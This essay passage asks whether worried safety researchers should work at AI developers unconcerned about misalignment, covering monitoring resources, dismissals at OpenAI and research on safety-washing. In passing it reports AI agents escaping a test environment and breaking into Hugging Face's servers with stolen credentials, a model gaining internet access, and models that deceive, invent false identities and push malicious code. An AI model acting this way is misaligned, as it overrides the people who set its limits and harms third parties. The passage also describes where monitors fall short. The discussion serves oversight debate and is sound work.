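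In another of Pace's comparisons, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government. A group of citizens also takes up arms, planning to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them. In his last example, a company that used to work on safety starts building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than a rival's and slightly smarter about safety. He asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies.

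The two sets of analogies differ mainly in a factual assumption. The second doomsday device puts all of humanity at risk, including its builders, while Ukraine's army does not when it defends the country. Alexander's comparisons are apt if a careful company has a good chance of controlling what it builds, and Pace's are apt if it doesn't. Much of the disagreement about duty therefore depends on the first premise about consequences, which Mowshowitz is very unsure about.

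Neither man's examples include anyone like Shlegeris's ten. The nearest equivalent would be someone who joins Pace's second militia to stop its ammunition dump from exploding. That person needn't believe the militia is better than the cartels or ought to win. Buterin's test also gives a different result here, because if worried people at every company, careful or careless, only monitored the models and reported what they found, the world would be safer and nobody would be using their own virtue to justify racing.

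### The moral argument against taking part

Some people would still say that the ten should not be there. Written out in full, their argument has four steps:

1. It is wrong to impose a serious risk of death on everyone without their consent.
2. The company is doing this.
3. Everyone who works for the company helps it.
4. The good that people do in their own jobs cannot make it right to help.

Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in 2025, accepts most of the first two steps. He puts the chance that the technology will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks Anthropic might well play an important part in that. He believes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify it. The only acceptable reason he sees for a company to try to build superintelligence is that someone else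 might otherwise do it. The leaders of an unconcerned developer would reject the second step, as Mensch does at Mistral, but that hardly helps an employee who thinks they are mistaken.

The third step is plainly true of people who make the models more capable, but it is harder to apply to safety staff. They may still help the company by making a model fit to sell, or by lending it a respectability it hasn't earned. How much they help depends on the work they do. Training a model to follow customers' instructions contributes directly to the product, while looking for evidence that the model is scheming contributes much less and may uncover a reason to delay its release.

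If the fourth step allows no exceptions, a person who could halve the risk of extinction by working at the company, and couldn't do so from outside, would still have to leave. Everyone else would then face twice the risk. Few people would accept this, and Mowshowitz's demand for a very good reason doesn't require it. A more moderate version would let people stay if they do a lot of good, if that good comes from the job itself, and if they couldn't do as much elsewhere. This standard is still demanding, and whether safety staff meet it depends on what they achieve.

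The other arguments for leaving also apply to some employees more than others. Capabilities researchers shorten the time the world has to prepare, while safety staff do so only if their work speeds up capabilities. Bengio's call for skills applies especially to safety staff, because they already know the work that LawZero and similar groups want done. Anyone can warn the public, as Coxon did, whatever their job was. SURA, as Alexander defines it, does not distinguish between capabilities and safety jobs, and this is one of the best reasons for a safety researcher to hesitate before following it.

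### George and the keener rival

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams described a case that tests the argument. George has a doctorate in chemistry but is in poor health and can't find work, so his wife has to support him and their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the post will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. The colleague is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him.

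A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences alone, would say George should take the job because his family would have an income and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams objected that utilitarians would find this obviously right. He argued that they leave no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and that they hold George just as responsible for what the rival will do if he refuses. They also expect him to set aside a conviction he has built his life around, as if it were one preference among many, which Williams called an attack on George's integrity.

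A capabilities researcher who says that someone less careful would otherwise do the work is in almost exactly George's position. Halberstadt, who wants worried people to take alignment jobs, faces the same difficulty. In a footnote, he asks whether his reasons would also justify working on capabilities, and admits that he has no clear-cut answer. He settles the matter by saying that capabilities research is obviously bad, whereas work on aligning present-day models is borderline. He is using a judgement like George's to stop a utilitarian argument from extending to capabilities work.

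The comparison fits safety staff less well. They do good by being better at their jobs, whereas George would do some good only by being worse at his than his rival. He would also abhor the work he did every day, while safety researchers' work expresses their convictions. Some might even feel they had betrayed those convictions if they left the models unwatched.

The rival is different too, since a safety researcher's replacement would probably be less worried rather than more zealous. A commenter on Halberstadt's post thought that this could weaken the case for staying, because if someone else will do the job just as well, the first person can be useful elsewhere. Halberstadt answered that an equally talented replacement would work on whatever mattered to the employer, such as releasing the current model, and neglect research that might hold for more advanced systems. An unconcerned developer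 might not look for a replacement at all. The older chemist's argument would then no longer apply, but there would be a simpler reason to stay, which is that nobody else would do the work.

Safety researchers can nevertheless end up in George's position without changing jobs. A manager might tell the team to stop looking for scheming and make the model more reliable for customers, or to train away visible signs of misbehaviour so that a release can go ahead. Researchers who agree may argue, as the older chemist did, that someone else would do the work with fewer qualms. Such requests are likely at an unconcerned developer, because its leaders see little point in the team's original work.

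Williams thought integrity should sometimes give way. In the same essay he imagined a traveller, Jim, who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one himself. Williams thought Jim probably should, though he objected to treating it as an easy calculation. Human extinction would be far worse than twenty deaths, which makes it more important to prevent but also worse to help cause, so people can't decide whether to stay from the size of the stakes alone.

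### Carlsmith's answer, and what it leaves open

Carlsmith is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic does more good than harm. He feels worse about the industry when he pictures it without the company, but he realises this comparison could mislead him, because the people who work there would be doing something else instead. He doesn't think his decision to join depends on the company's overall effect, since an employee can do good at a company that is harmful on balance.

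Carlsmith starts with a presumption against working at a harmful institution because, to a first approximation, new employees strengthen whatever their institution is already doing. The presumption fails if a person's own work pushes hard enough in a better direction. He says we have to examine this case by case, allowing for bias, uncertainty and time-tested rules of thumb. A safety researcher at an unconcerned developer might overcome the presumption by installing monitors, but probably not if they end up improving its products.

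This answers the question about consequences. Carlsmith recognises a second question, whether a person may take such a job even if it does good. He believes that some people he knows are right to work at institutions that may do harm, and he bases this on what he calls a reasonably strong intuition. He doesn't try to settle the question in detail, and says only that if the intuition is reliable, the harm a company does isn't enough on its own to show that nobody should work there. That defeats the fourth step of the moral argument in its absolute form. Someone with the opposite intuition about George will want to know why this one deserves more trust. The two people Carlsmith names, Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, also work at Anthropic, so they don't test the intuition in the hardest cases.

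One commenter wrote that Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and complained that he had ignored an obvious alternative, which was to work against the company, for example by lobbying for an international treaty to restrain all AI developers. Another commenter thought that Carlsmith had simply weighed the arguments differently. His post does discuss attempts to restrain AI development. He supports them, but doubts that people outside the companies are always better placed to help, because a company can share credible evidence of danger, set an example to the industry and support regulation. Its leaders decide whether to do these things. Carlsmith is wary of counting on Anthropic to do them when they would seriously hurt its business, and it would be foolish to count on an unconcerned developer to do them at all. Somebody whose main aim is to restrain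 AI development should therefore probably work outside such a company.

Carlsmith also considers the idea that we should choose as if for everyone who reasons as we do. Like Karnofsky, he doesn't think it obliges Anthropic to stop, because some of its competitors would race regardless. The idea applies better to ten worried employees at one company. They probably have similar beliefs and read the same arguments, so if one of them finds a good reason to resign, the rest may find it too. Each should therefore consider what would happen if all ten left. Halberstadt thinks that employees who resign together have far more influence than people who refuse to apply. But they can only do it once, and the company might then have nobody who would notice a scheming model.

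## Whether the staff can get anything done before they are overruled or dismissed

Safety staff who stay at an unconcerned developer could fail in four ways. Managers could refuse them the computing power and colleagues they need. Leaders could hear their advice and do the opposite. The company could keep them off the project that worries them most, or it could fire them.

A team can suffer one of these failures without the others. For example, within about a week in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had done badly in safety tests and fired three of its safety researchers. Losing access to a model does more damage than losing an argument about its release date, because the team can no longer monitor the model.

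### The workflow objection

Shlegeris wants the ten to use safeguards that don't make anyone else's job harder. Rohin Shah, commenting on *Ten people on the inside*, wrote that almost no useful safeguard meets this condition, and called this by far his biggest objection. Shah leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, so he knows what it takes to get safeguards into a large company's systems.

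Shah thinks Shlegeris vastly underestimates how complicated those systems are and how many constraints the people who build them work under. Suppose the ten want to monitor a new coding agent. They have to find out where it runs, what it records and who can give them access, and each time they ask, they interrupt an engineer with other work to do. Shah counts these interruptions as part of the burden. He didn't spell them out at first because they were so familiar to him.

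Another commenter agreed, saying that engineers move on as soon as something barely works, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. Engineers who don't believe that models scheme would see no benefit in a monitor for scheming.

Shah then edited his comment to make one exception, for asynchronous monitoring of the AI systems that a company uses internally. An asynchronous monitor reads records of what an AI has already done, while a synchronous one delays each action until it has checked it. Shah expects asynchronous monitoring to make some people's work slightly harder, but he thinks the ten could overcome this. They could also use the same records to produce analyses the company wants, which would give managers a reason to keep the system running.

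This exception covers much of what Shlegeris has in mind. Someone defending the plan replied to Shah that the ten would mostly work on internal systems, and that Google's systems are more complicated than most. Shah said he might change his mind about a company that gave its employees enough freedom, such as one willing to ignore laws. A developer that is careless about misalignment may also be careless about permissions and approvals, and the ten could take advantage of that.

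However, an asynchronous monitor can't stop a fast attack. Chan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, because they needed information for a task. A monitor that read the records afterwards might have discovered the break-in only after it had succeeded. To prevent it, someone would have had to cut the agents off from the internet or make them wait for approval, and the engineers running the tests would have noticed either change. Asynchronous monitoring is more useful against slow misbehaviour, such as a model tampering with its successor's training over several weeks.

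When Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025, Shah still thought that working out what safety work to do was easier than getting it done among the competing constraints of a leading AI company. He headed an established safety team. At a developer unconcerned about safety, engineers would have even less reason to put up with interruptions, although a younger company might have simpler systems.

### How much computing power they would get

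Estimates of the team's share of the company's computing power range from 0.3% to 3%, and all of them start from the team's 1% share of the headcount.

The commenter who persuaded Shlegeris to say 3% thought that, besides monitoring, the ten staff might train a model to make forecasts and give advice, which many people at the company could use.

Shah also starts from 1% but lowers it to about 0.3%, for two reasons. Capabilities research uses enormous amounts of computing power, so a safety team would need less of it than its headcount suggests. And whatever the ten want to do is probably less useful to the company than its other researchers' work, because otherwise those researchers would already be doing it. He would expect a very well-chosen team to get something like 1%, but he sees no reason to assume that the worried employees would be well chosen.

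His second reason assumes that a company already does most of what would be useful to it, but companies in a hurry overlook things. For example, a monitor that catches coding agents cheating on their tests could save engineers time even if nobody has built one yet. Even so, managers who haven't noticed that a project is useful are unlikely to fund it generously, so Shah's figure still seems more realistic than 3%.

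Another commenter suggested converting the percentages into dollars. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing power, 3% is $300 million, 1% is $100 million and 0.3% is $30 million. The commenter asked whether a rushed and unreasonable company would really give 3% to people working on a topic it didn't care about, at the expense of people working on topics it did care about.

The disagreement matters less because Shah believes a team can do useful safety work with 0.3% of the company's computing power. If the company's internal use of AI takes up a tenth of its computing power, the team's share would equal 3% of what the systems it monitors use. That might be enough for a small model to read most of the records, or for a better one to read a sample. It probably wouldn't be enough for a top-grade reasoning model to read everything at maximum effort, which is how OpenAI monitors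 its own coding agents. The limit would restrict alignment research more than monitoring, since that research may require training large models repeatedly.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and another researcher, Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on this problem over the next four years, far more than any of the figures above.

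The words "so far" make a large difference, because OpenAI was acquiring computing power very quickly. If what it had secured by 2023 was enough for one year's work, and its use then doubled every year, it would use 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 times that amount over four years. The promised fifth of the original amount would be about 1.3% of the total. This helps explain why the commenter who wanted to see the figures in money thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had ever promised. The company had also promised the computing power to the problem, not to the Superalignment team, and it expected other teams to contribute.

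OpenAI doesn't seem to have delivered even the computing power it had promised the team. In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, after speaking to about half a dozen people who knew how the team worked, that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests and that it had never come close to getting the promised share. Leike, who had resigned a few days earlier, wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) gives his main complaint in its title. Sutskever left in the same month, but he had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November, so his departure is harder to interpret.

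OpenAI then dissolved the team, which had lasted about ten months. In that time, the team published research on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers. These were real but modest results for a team with two such senior leaders and a public promise behind it.

More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He didn't think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "individually giving up". He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks. This is one critic's account. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate.

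The 16 who remained would count as a small safety team. Kokotajlo, who had friends among them, said OpenAI had let some of the Superalignment staff move to other teams and continue similar work. A company can therefore dissolve a safety team without ending its work, though the researchers lose a leader who can argue for them. Kokotajlo regretted not leaving earlier, but he thought he had probably done some good while he was there.

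Kokotajlo saw the events of November 2023 as the turning point. Altman returned within days of his removal, and three board members who cared about AGI safety lost their seats. Safety staff at an unconcerned developer would probably never have had such allies on the board, or a public promise to hold the company to. They would also be less disappointed, because a ten-person team would not plan its work around getting 20% of the company's compute. Superalignment's experience is strong evidence that a company under commercial pressure will underfund ambitious alignment research, but weaker evidence about monitoring that uses a fraction of one per cent of compute.

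OpenAI disbanded another group, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026. According to the newsletter Platformer, the team had six or seven members, whom the company moved to other jobs, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation. The team mainly helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, so disbanding it probably made little difference to how well OpenAI could detect a misaligned model. But it shows how easily a company can disband a team of this size without firing anyone.

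### Kept away from the project that matters

A team with enough computing power still has to know what to watch. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* thought the company might stop information from passing between its teams, and had heard that this already happens to some extent. The ten safety staff could not then inspect risky work themselves. They would have to persuade a colleague on each team to do it for them, and those colleagues may think it pointless.

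The same commenter described a more extreme possibility. If AI automates most of the research, a handful of trusted people could build a superintelligence in secret while everyone else carries on with ordinary products. Leaders might want this because they feared leaks or planned to seize power. The ten would still have their jobs and budget, but they would be monitoring only the models outside the secret project.

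Shah doubted that companies need to do any of this on purpose. He thought information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people unless someone works to improve it. He acknowledged that he might be generalising too much from Google, but he was willing to bet that more OpenAI and Anthropic employees would agree with him than disagree. If he is right, the ten will have to spend part of their time finding out what their company is doing.

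Outsiders can hardly tell how often companies exclude safety staff from important projects, because staff who don't know about a project can't complain about being left out. The safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 had been included in such projects. One had worked on why its newest models had become harder to monitor, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They had better access than most members of a small safety team could hope for, and that access was part of what got them into trouble.

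### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the beginning of October 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some of the information had gone to an outside AI safety organisation. About a week later, the three published a letter to the bodies responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. In it, Korbak and colleagues gave a different explanation for each case:

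- *Korbak* was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. The letter maintains that the company was still writing its rules for such an investigation while it was going on, and that he made every effort to follow them. He said separately that OpenAI told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details. Talking to METR was his job.
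- *Balesni* was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, so that people can still follow a model's reasoning and check it for signs of trouble. By his account, he discussed this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- *Wang* had access to an executive's email because she was helping with recruitment. She had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared among her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

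They also denied giving a journalist information about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the resulting article had damaged their own attempts to get companies to limit such designs.

OpenAI answered the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). Chan reports that the company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI did not say what each person had done.

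Outsiders can't check either account, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence and the three researchers naturally want to appear careful. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a rule about sensitive information while doing what he believes is his job, especially if the rules are changing. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, but no public evidence proves or disproves that motive.

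Wang had jointly led the programme that writes OpenAI's safety cases, Korbak had co-written its safety strategy, and Balesni thought that senior people supported his work. If people in their position can lose their jobs within days, ten people with little political capital can't rely on being too awkward to fire. Losing three people would also take away more of their company's safety capacity, since three is almost a third of a team of ten but between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's roughly 200 safety staff.

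In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on safety for a time, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his supposed leak was a document about future safety measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. He was also an ally of Ilya Sutskever, so internal politics may have contributed to his dismissal.

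Aschenbrenner and Korbak both say they lost their jobs over contact with outside safety researchers, and Balesni's work also depended on such contact. This is a problem for Shlegeris's plan, in which outsiders do most of the inventing and testing. Some of the help the ten need carries little risk, because they can install a published monitoring technique without telling outsiders how their company's models behave. But if the technique fails on those models, its inventors can't fix it unless someone describes the failure to them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. An unconcerned developer might well respond to such a request by forbidding that work.

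Dismissals can also restrict the people who stay. The letter is largely about former colleagues who, its authors believe, no longer know what they can do without risking their jobs. Researchers in that position may stop asking difficult questions, which leaves the company no need to fire them.

The three were worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext for ending its work with METR, but so far it has not. In November 2026 it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its safety from inside the company, an arrangement described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication, but the collaboration has continued without the employee who was METR's technical contact.

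### The petition that OpenAI's leaders supported

In 2026, OpenAI also did several things that employees worried about safety had wanted. These are the best evidence that safety staff can succeed, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the staff caused them.

In late July, employees of leading AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,171 signatures. They warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow that progress. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories, about a third.

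*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the signatories' employers. Far more people signed at OpenAI than work on its safety team, so many of them must work on other things. An employee who had thought only a few colleagues were worried could see hundreds of names.

Yet the petition is weak evidence that employees can push their leaders into anything, because leaders joined them in asking the government for help. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), the petition was a response to the break-in at Hugging Face a week earlier, which Altman had called the first security incident he felt physically. The official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it.

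Supporting it also required no immediate sacrifice from the companies. It called for government action and acknowledged that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed but added what would have been a harder request, that companies start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government got involved.

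### Two pauses and a cancelled model

OpenAI briefly slowed down on its own. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explained that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

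An incident therefore led directly to the September pause. The reason for the August one is less clear, but it came about four weeks after the Hugging Face break-in became public, when OpenAI was under intense scrutiny and METR was investigating. Public accounts don't mention employees pressing for either pause. Safety staff are still relevant, because somebody had to notice what the research model was doing and report it to someone with the authority to stop the training. A company that wasn't monitoring the model might have continued training it without knowing that anything had happened.

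The cancelled model is stronger evidence that safety staff have influence. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly in alignment tests. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what it was supposed to do in order to finish a task.

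This decision was commercially costly. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came the day before OpenAI's annual event for developers, that some customers were promising to switch to Anthropic, and that investors were already reacting badly to talk of safety problems. He gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit for the decision, which it seems to have made on its own, but he finds it incredibly worrying that a private company was making it at all.

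Safety staff seem to have had influence here because the company's leaders were willing to act on their test results. Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, expects influence to work the same way at Anthropic. He doubts that ordinary employees can do much to sway high-stakes decisions by pressuring the leadership, but thinks evidence could change the leaders' minds.

The incidents of the summer may have made OpenAI's leaders more receptive. On the day they cancelled the model, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a study of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, Astra had invented false identities to deceive software developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects, and it made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Releasing an even more deceptive successor would have been hard to defend.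 Nobody outside the company can tell whether the same test results would have stopped a release a year earlier, when there was no scandal.

An unconcerned developer might cancel a model like this for commercial reasons, because customers don't want an AI that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. But OpenAI had a head of safety systems, an established set of tests and a standard that a model could fail to meet. Ten worried employees would have to create the tests themselves and then persuade someone more powerful to act on the results. Jackson thinks companies that are further behind, such as Google, Meta and Musk's AI company, have huge incentives to ignore such concerns and release their models.

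The decision also had a limited effect on the risk from misalignment. OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model, and it introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company that keeps a model from customers can still use it to write code or do research, where a scheming model could do some of its worst damage. The ten might therefore achieve more by monitoring internal systems, which they could do without winning an argument about a release.

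### What is known about xAI and Meta

Outsiders know least about safety staff at the companies that look least concerned. xAI is the main exception. Its safety team, which Mentat puts at two or three people, is the clearest case of a team without resources. Those people were responsible for stopping customers from misusing a popular chatbot, so they would have had little time to look for scheming, even if they had wanted to.

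CNN reported in January 2026 that three xAI safety staff had announced their departures within a few weeks, and that Musk had told a meeting he was unhappy about restrictions on the company's image generator. The public reasons for the departures are unclear, so it would be wrong to assume that he drove them out. But his reported complaint was about restrictions that users would notice, and monitoring the company's own agents would not have affected the images users could make.

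Devin Kim's lawsuit concerns a different activity, the safety presentation he was due to give to xAI's leaders. A court has yet to establish why xAI fired him. But if the presentation was the reason, trying to persuade the leadership was the dangerous part of his work, and a team in a similar position might last longer by installing safeguards quietly and saving its evidence until someone wants to hear it. The drawback is that leaders who never hear about a problem can't decide to fix it.

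The petition exposed a disagreement among Meta's leaders. Zuckerberg published an attack on the idea the same day, arguing that predicting AI doom and centralising control were more dangerous, but his chief scientist signed. Huxiu took this as evidence of how divided the industry had become. It also suggests that people who take the danger seriously can reach senior positions at a company whose chief executive is much less worried.

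A chief scientist can disagree in public more easily than ten ordinary researchers can, and the petition contained no demands of Meta itself. It would be more informative to know what happened when someone at Meta tried to delay a model or asked for a larger share of its computing power. No comparable dispute has become public at Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Their leaders may tolerate safety staff, or the companies may employ too few of them for a dispute to arise.

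## Whether their presence makes the company look safer than it is

The safety-washing objection is that a safety team may lead outsiders to trust a company more than its conduct deserves, even if the team changes nothing inside the company. (Some researchers use the term differently. *Safety Washing*, for example, applies it to tests that overestimate how safe a model is.) If the objection is right, the team could do careful work and still leave the world in more danger than if its members had never joined.

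The objection is a claim about cause and effect, and it could fail at any of four steps:

1. *The company hires safety staff and outsiders hear about them.* Evidence would have to show that recruits, customers or officials know the team exists.
2. *Outsiders infer that the company is careful.* The best test would compare opinions of the same company with and without a safety team.
3. *They trust it more than its conduct warrants.* This requires some independent measure of the conduct.
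4. *They put less pressure on it.* Somebody who would otherwise have turned down a job, cancelled a contract or supported a law would have to decide not to.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether having a safety team makes an AI company look safer than it is. The nearest evidence comes from research on diversity programmes and environmental pledges, where companies also have reasons to look better than they are.

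### The critics' case

*beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a safety version of greenwashing, in which a company might start a safety team and feature it in the media "but not give it a lot of power". According to the post, people could then go to work for a harmful company because they misunderstand it, the public may feel safe and prepare less, and the company has less reason to earn a good reputation it already enjoys. One commenter thought the safety teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already left people who worry about extinction "far too placated", and wanted those people to campaign for a moratorium instead.

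In 2024, Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the leading AI companies, took the argument furthest. He thought technical safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were probably doing harm, partly because looking serious about safety helps a company "recruit idealistic capability researchers, lobby politicians, and market to consumers".

Ellen's reasoning depends on the difference between how safe an AI system is and how safe people believe it is. He thinks nobody can make very general AI systems safe while companies are scaling them up so fast, so safety research inside the companies achieves almost nothing directly, but it does reassure people. A company needs investors, customers and the tolerance of governments, and in his view they would restrict it if they saw the danger. Safety staff therefore make restriction, the only thing that could work, less likely. He would prefer companies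 to abolish safety jobs that are nearly ceremonial and admit that they are scaling recklessly, though he doesn't expect them to.

One commenter restated this argument to Ellen's satisfaction, then disputed it. The commenter said it implies that we should want AI companies to spend less on safety, and wanted much stronger arguments before believing that. The commenter also doubted that investors and regulators can tell a good safety team from a poor one. If they can't, a talented researcher who refuses to join does little to damage the company's reputation. The commenter added that some safety work, such as monitoring for dangerous capabilities, could alarm outsiders. Ellen conceded that the point about judging a team's quality was fair. On monitoring, he replied that a company can boast that its AI is so powerful that it needs a whole team to watch it.

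The argument is much weaker for anyone who doesn't share Ellen's view that safety work is futile. If simple safeguards can control the first very capable AIs, as Karnofsky hopes, the harm done by the reassurance has to be weighed against the real benefit of the staff's work.

Ellen also objected to how people find these jobs. In 2023 he complained privately to 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, about its job board. 80,000 Hours described the listings as handpicked to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. Under AI safety, it listed jobs in IT support and product engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic. He suspected that more than half of the board's readers knew little about these companies' records and would assume that any job there made AI safer.

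The organisation disagreed that safety research at these companies does net harm, but it removed two of the jobs he had questioned. It also restored the links to its article on the risks of working for an AI company, after they had been accidentally dropped from the listings. After the departures from OpenAI in 2024, it limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. The job board's manager had lost confidence in OpenAI's priorities but argued that even a reckless company needs people to stop its models leaking. The manager didn't regard a listing as an endorsement, but critics answered that readers would, whatever the board intended.

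Since then the board has concentrated more on AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), in July it stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. About 88% of its users had been clicking only or mostly on jobs related to advanced AI. These users probably know more about AI companies than the newcomers Ellen had in mind, but a misleading listing would now reach more of the people these companies want to hire.

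### What people infer from a programme's existence

The closest experiments are about discrimination. Kaiser, Major and colleagues, in *Presumed Fair*, asked 245 white American adults to read about a fictional investment company. Some saw its diversity statement, and others saw a similarly worded mission statement. Some also saw promotion rates, which were either equal for white and minority employees or 28% for white employees and 10% for minority employees. Everyone then read about a Black broker who was suing the company, and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the company treated minorities.

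Those who saw the diversity statement gave an average of 4.63, and the others gave 4.33. The promotion figures made a much larger difference, with averages of 5.25 for equal promotions and 3.88 for unequal ones. When the researchers looked at each group separately, the diversity statement had a statistically significant effect only on people who had seen no figures.

In their second experiment, 66 white men saw a list of equally qualified male and female applicants, from which the company had picked seven men and three women to interview. The men rated the company's treatment of women at 5.65 if its managers took a training course on women's success, and at 5.05 if the course was about employees in general. When the course was about women's success, the men were also less willing to find in favour of women who sued (2.57 out of 7, compared with 3.23). The sample was small and recruited online.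 But *It's fair for us*, by Brady, Kaiser and colleagues, found a similar effect among women, who had more reason to be suspicious.

The results suggest that people rely on a programme's existence most when they know little about what the company does, and they usually know very little about whether its models are misaligned. A company can publish promotion rates, but it has no comparable figure for how often its models scheme, and an unconcerned developer may not have looked. Outsiders are therefore in a similar position to the participants who saw a statement but no figures.

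Experts can make this mistake too. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges tended to infer that an employer did not discriminate merely because it had grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, and they did so increasingly over time. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiffs had little power and when the case depended on something about the employer that nobody could observe. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* reports that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on such policies and procedures. Some of those employers may have deserved to win, but the policies and procedures were poor evidence of it. Kaiser's team cites a study of more than 700 organisations in which most diversity programmes had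 no relation to how diverse the management later became.

An AI regulator who has to judge a model's hidden aims faces the same difficulty as those judges, and might also settle for checking that a safety team exists. However, the experts who follow AI companies most closely seem to want more than that. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers knew that OpenAI had a large safety team and still gave the company a D+ for existential safety.

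In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examine the safety statements of leading AI companies and argue that the companies use them to establish their own authority and legitimacy. Their evidence covers only what companies write, and readers may not believe those statements.

### Whether trust reduces the pressure

Voluntary measures can weaken support for regulation. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) asked American voters, environmental activists and government officials how much they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described something companies might do voluntarily, such as using 30% or 70% recycled content, said that either half or all of the companies would take part, and asked about the strict rules again. Fairly modest voluntary measures reduced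 support in all three groups.

The researchers also used these results to simulate political contests. According to Malhotra (2019), supporters of regulation won 68% of the contests when companies did nothing. That fell to 16% even if every company adopted only weak measures, and to 4% if every company adopted strong ones. The effect was slight if only half of the companies took part. People cared more about how many companies took part than about how much each one did.

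This is awkward for Shlegeris, who wants every major AI developer to employ at least a few people who work on misalignment. Advocates of regulation can currently point to companies with no visible safety team. If the last of these companies hired ten safety staff, the industry could claim that every developer was dealing with the problem, and that might reassure the public more than a hundred extra researchers at Anthropic would.

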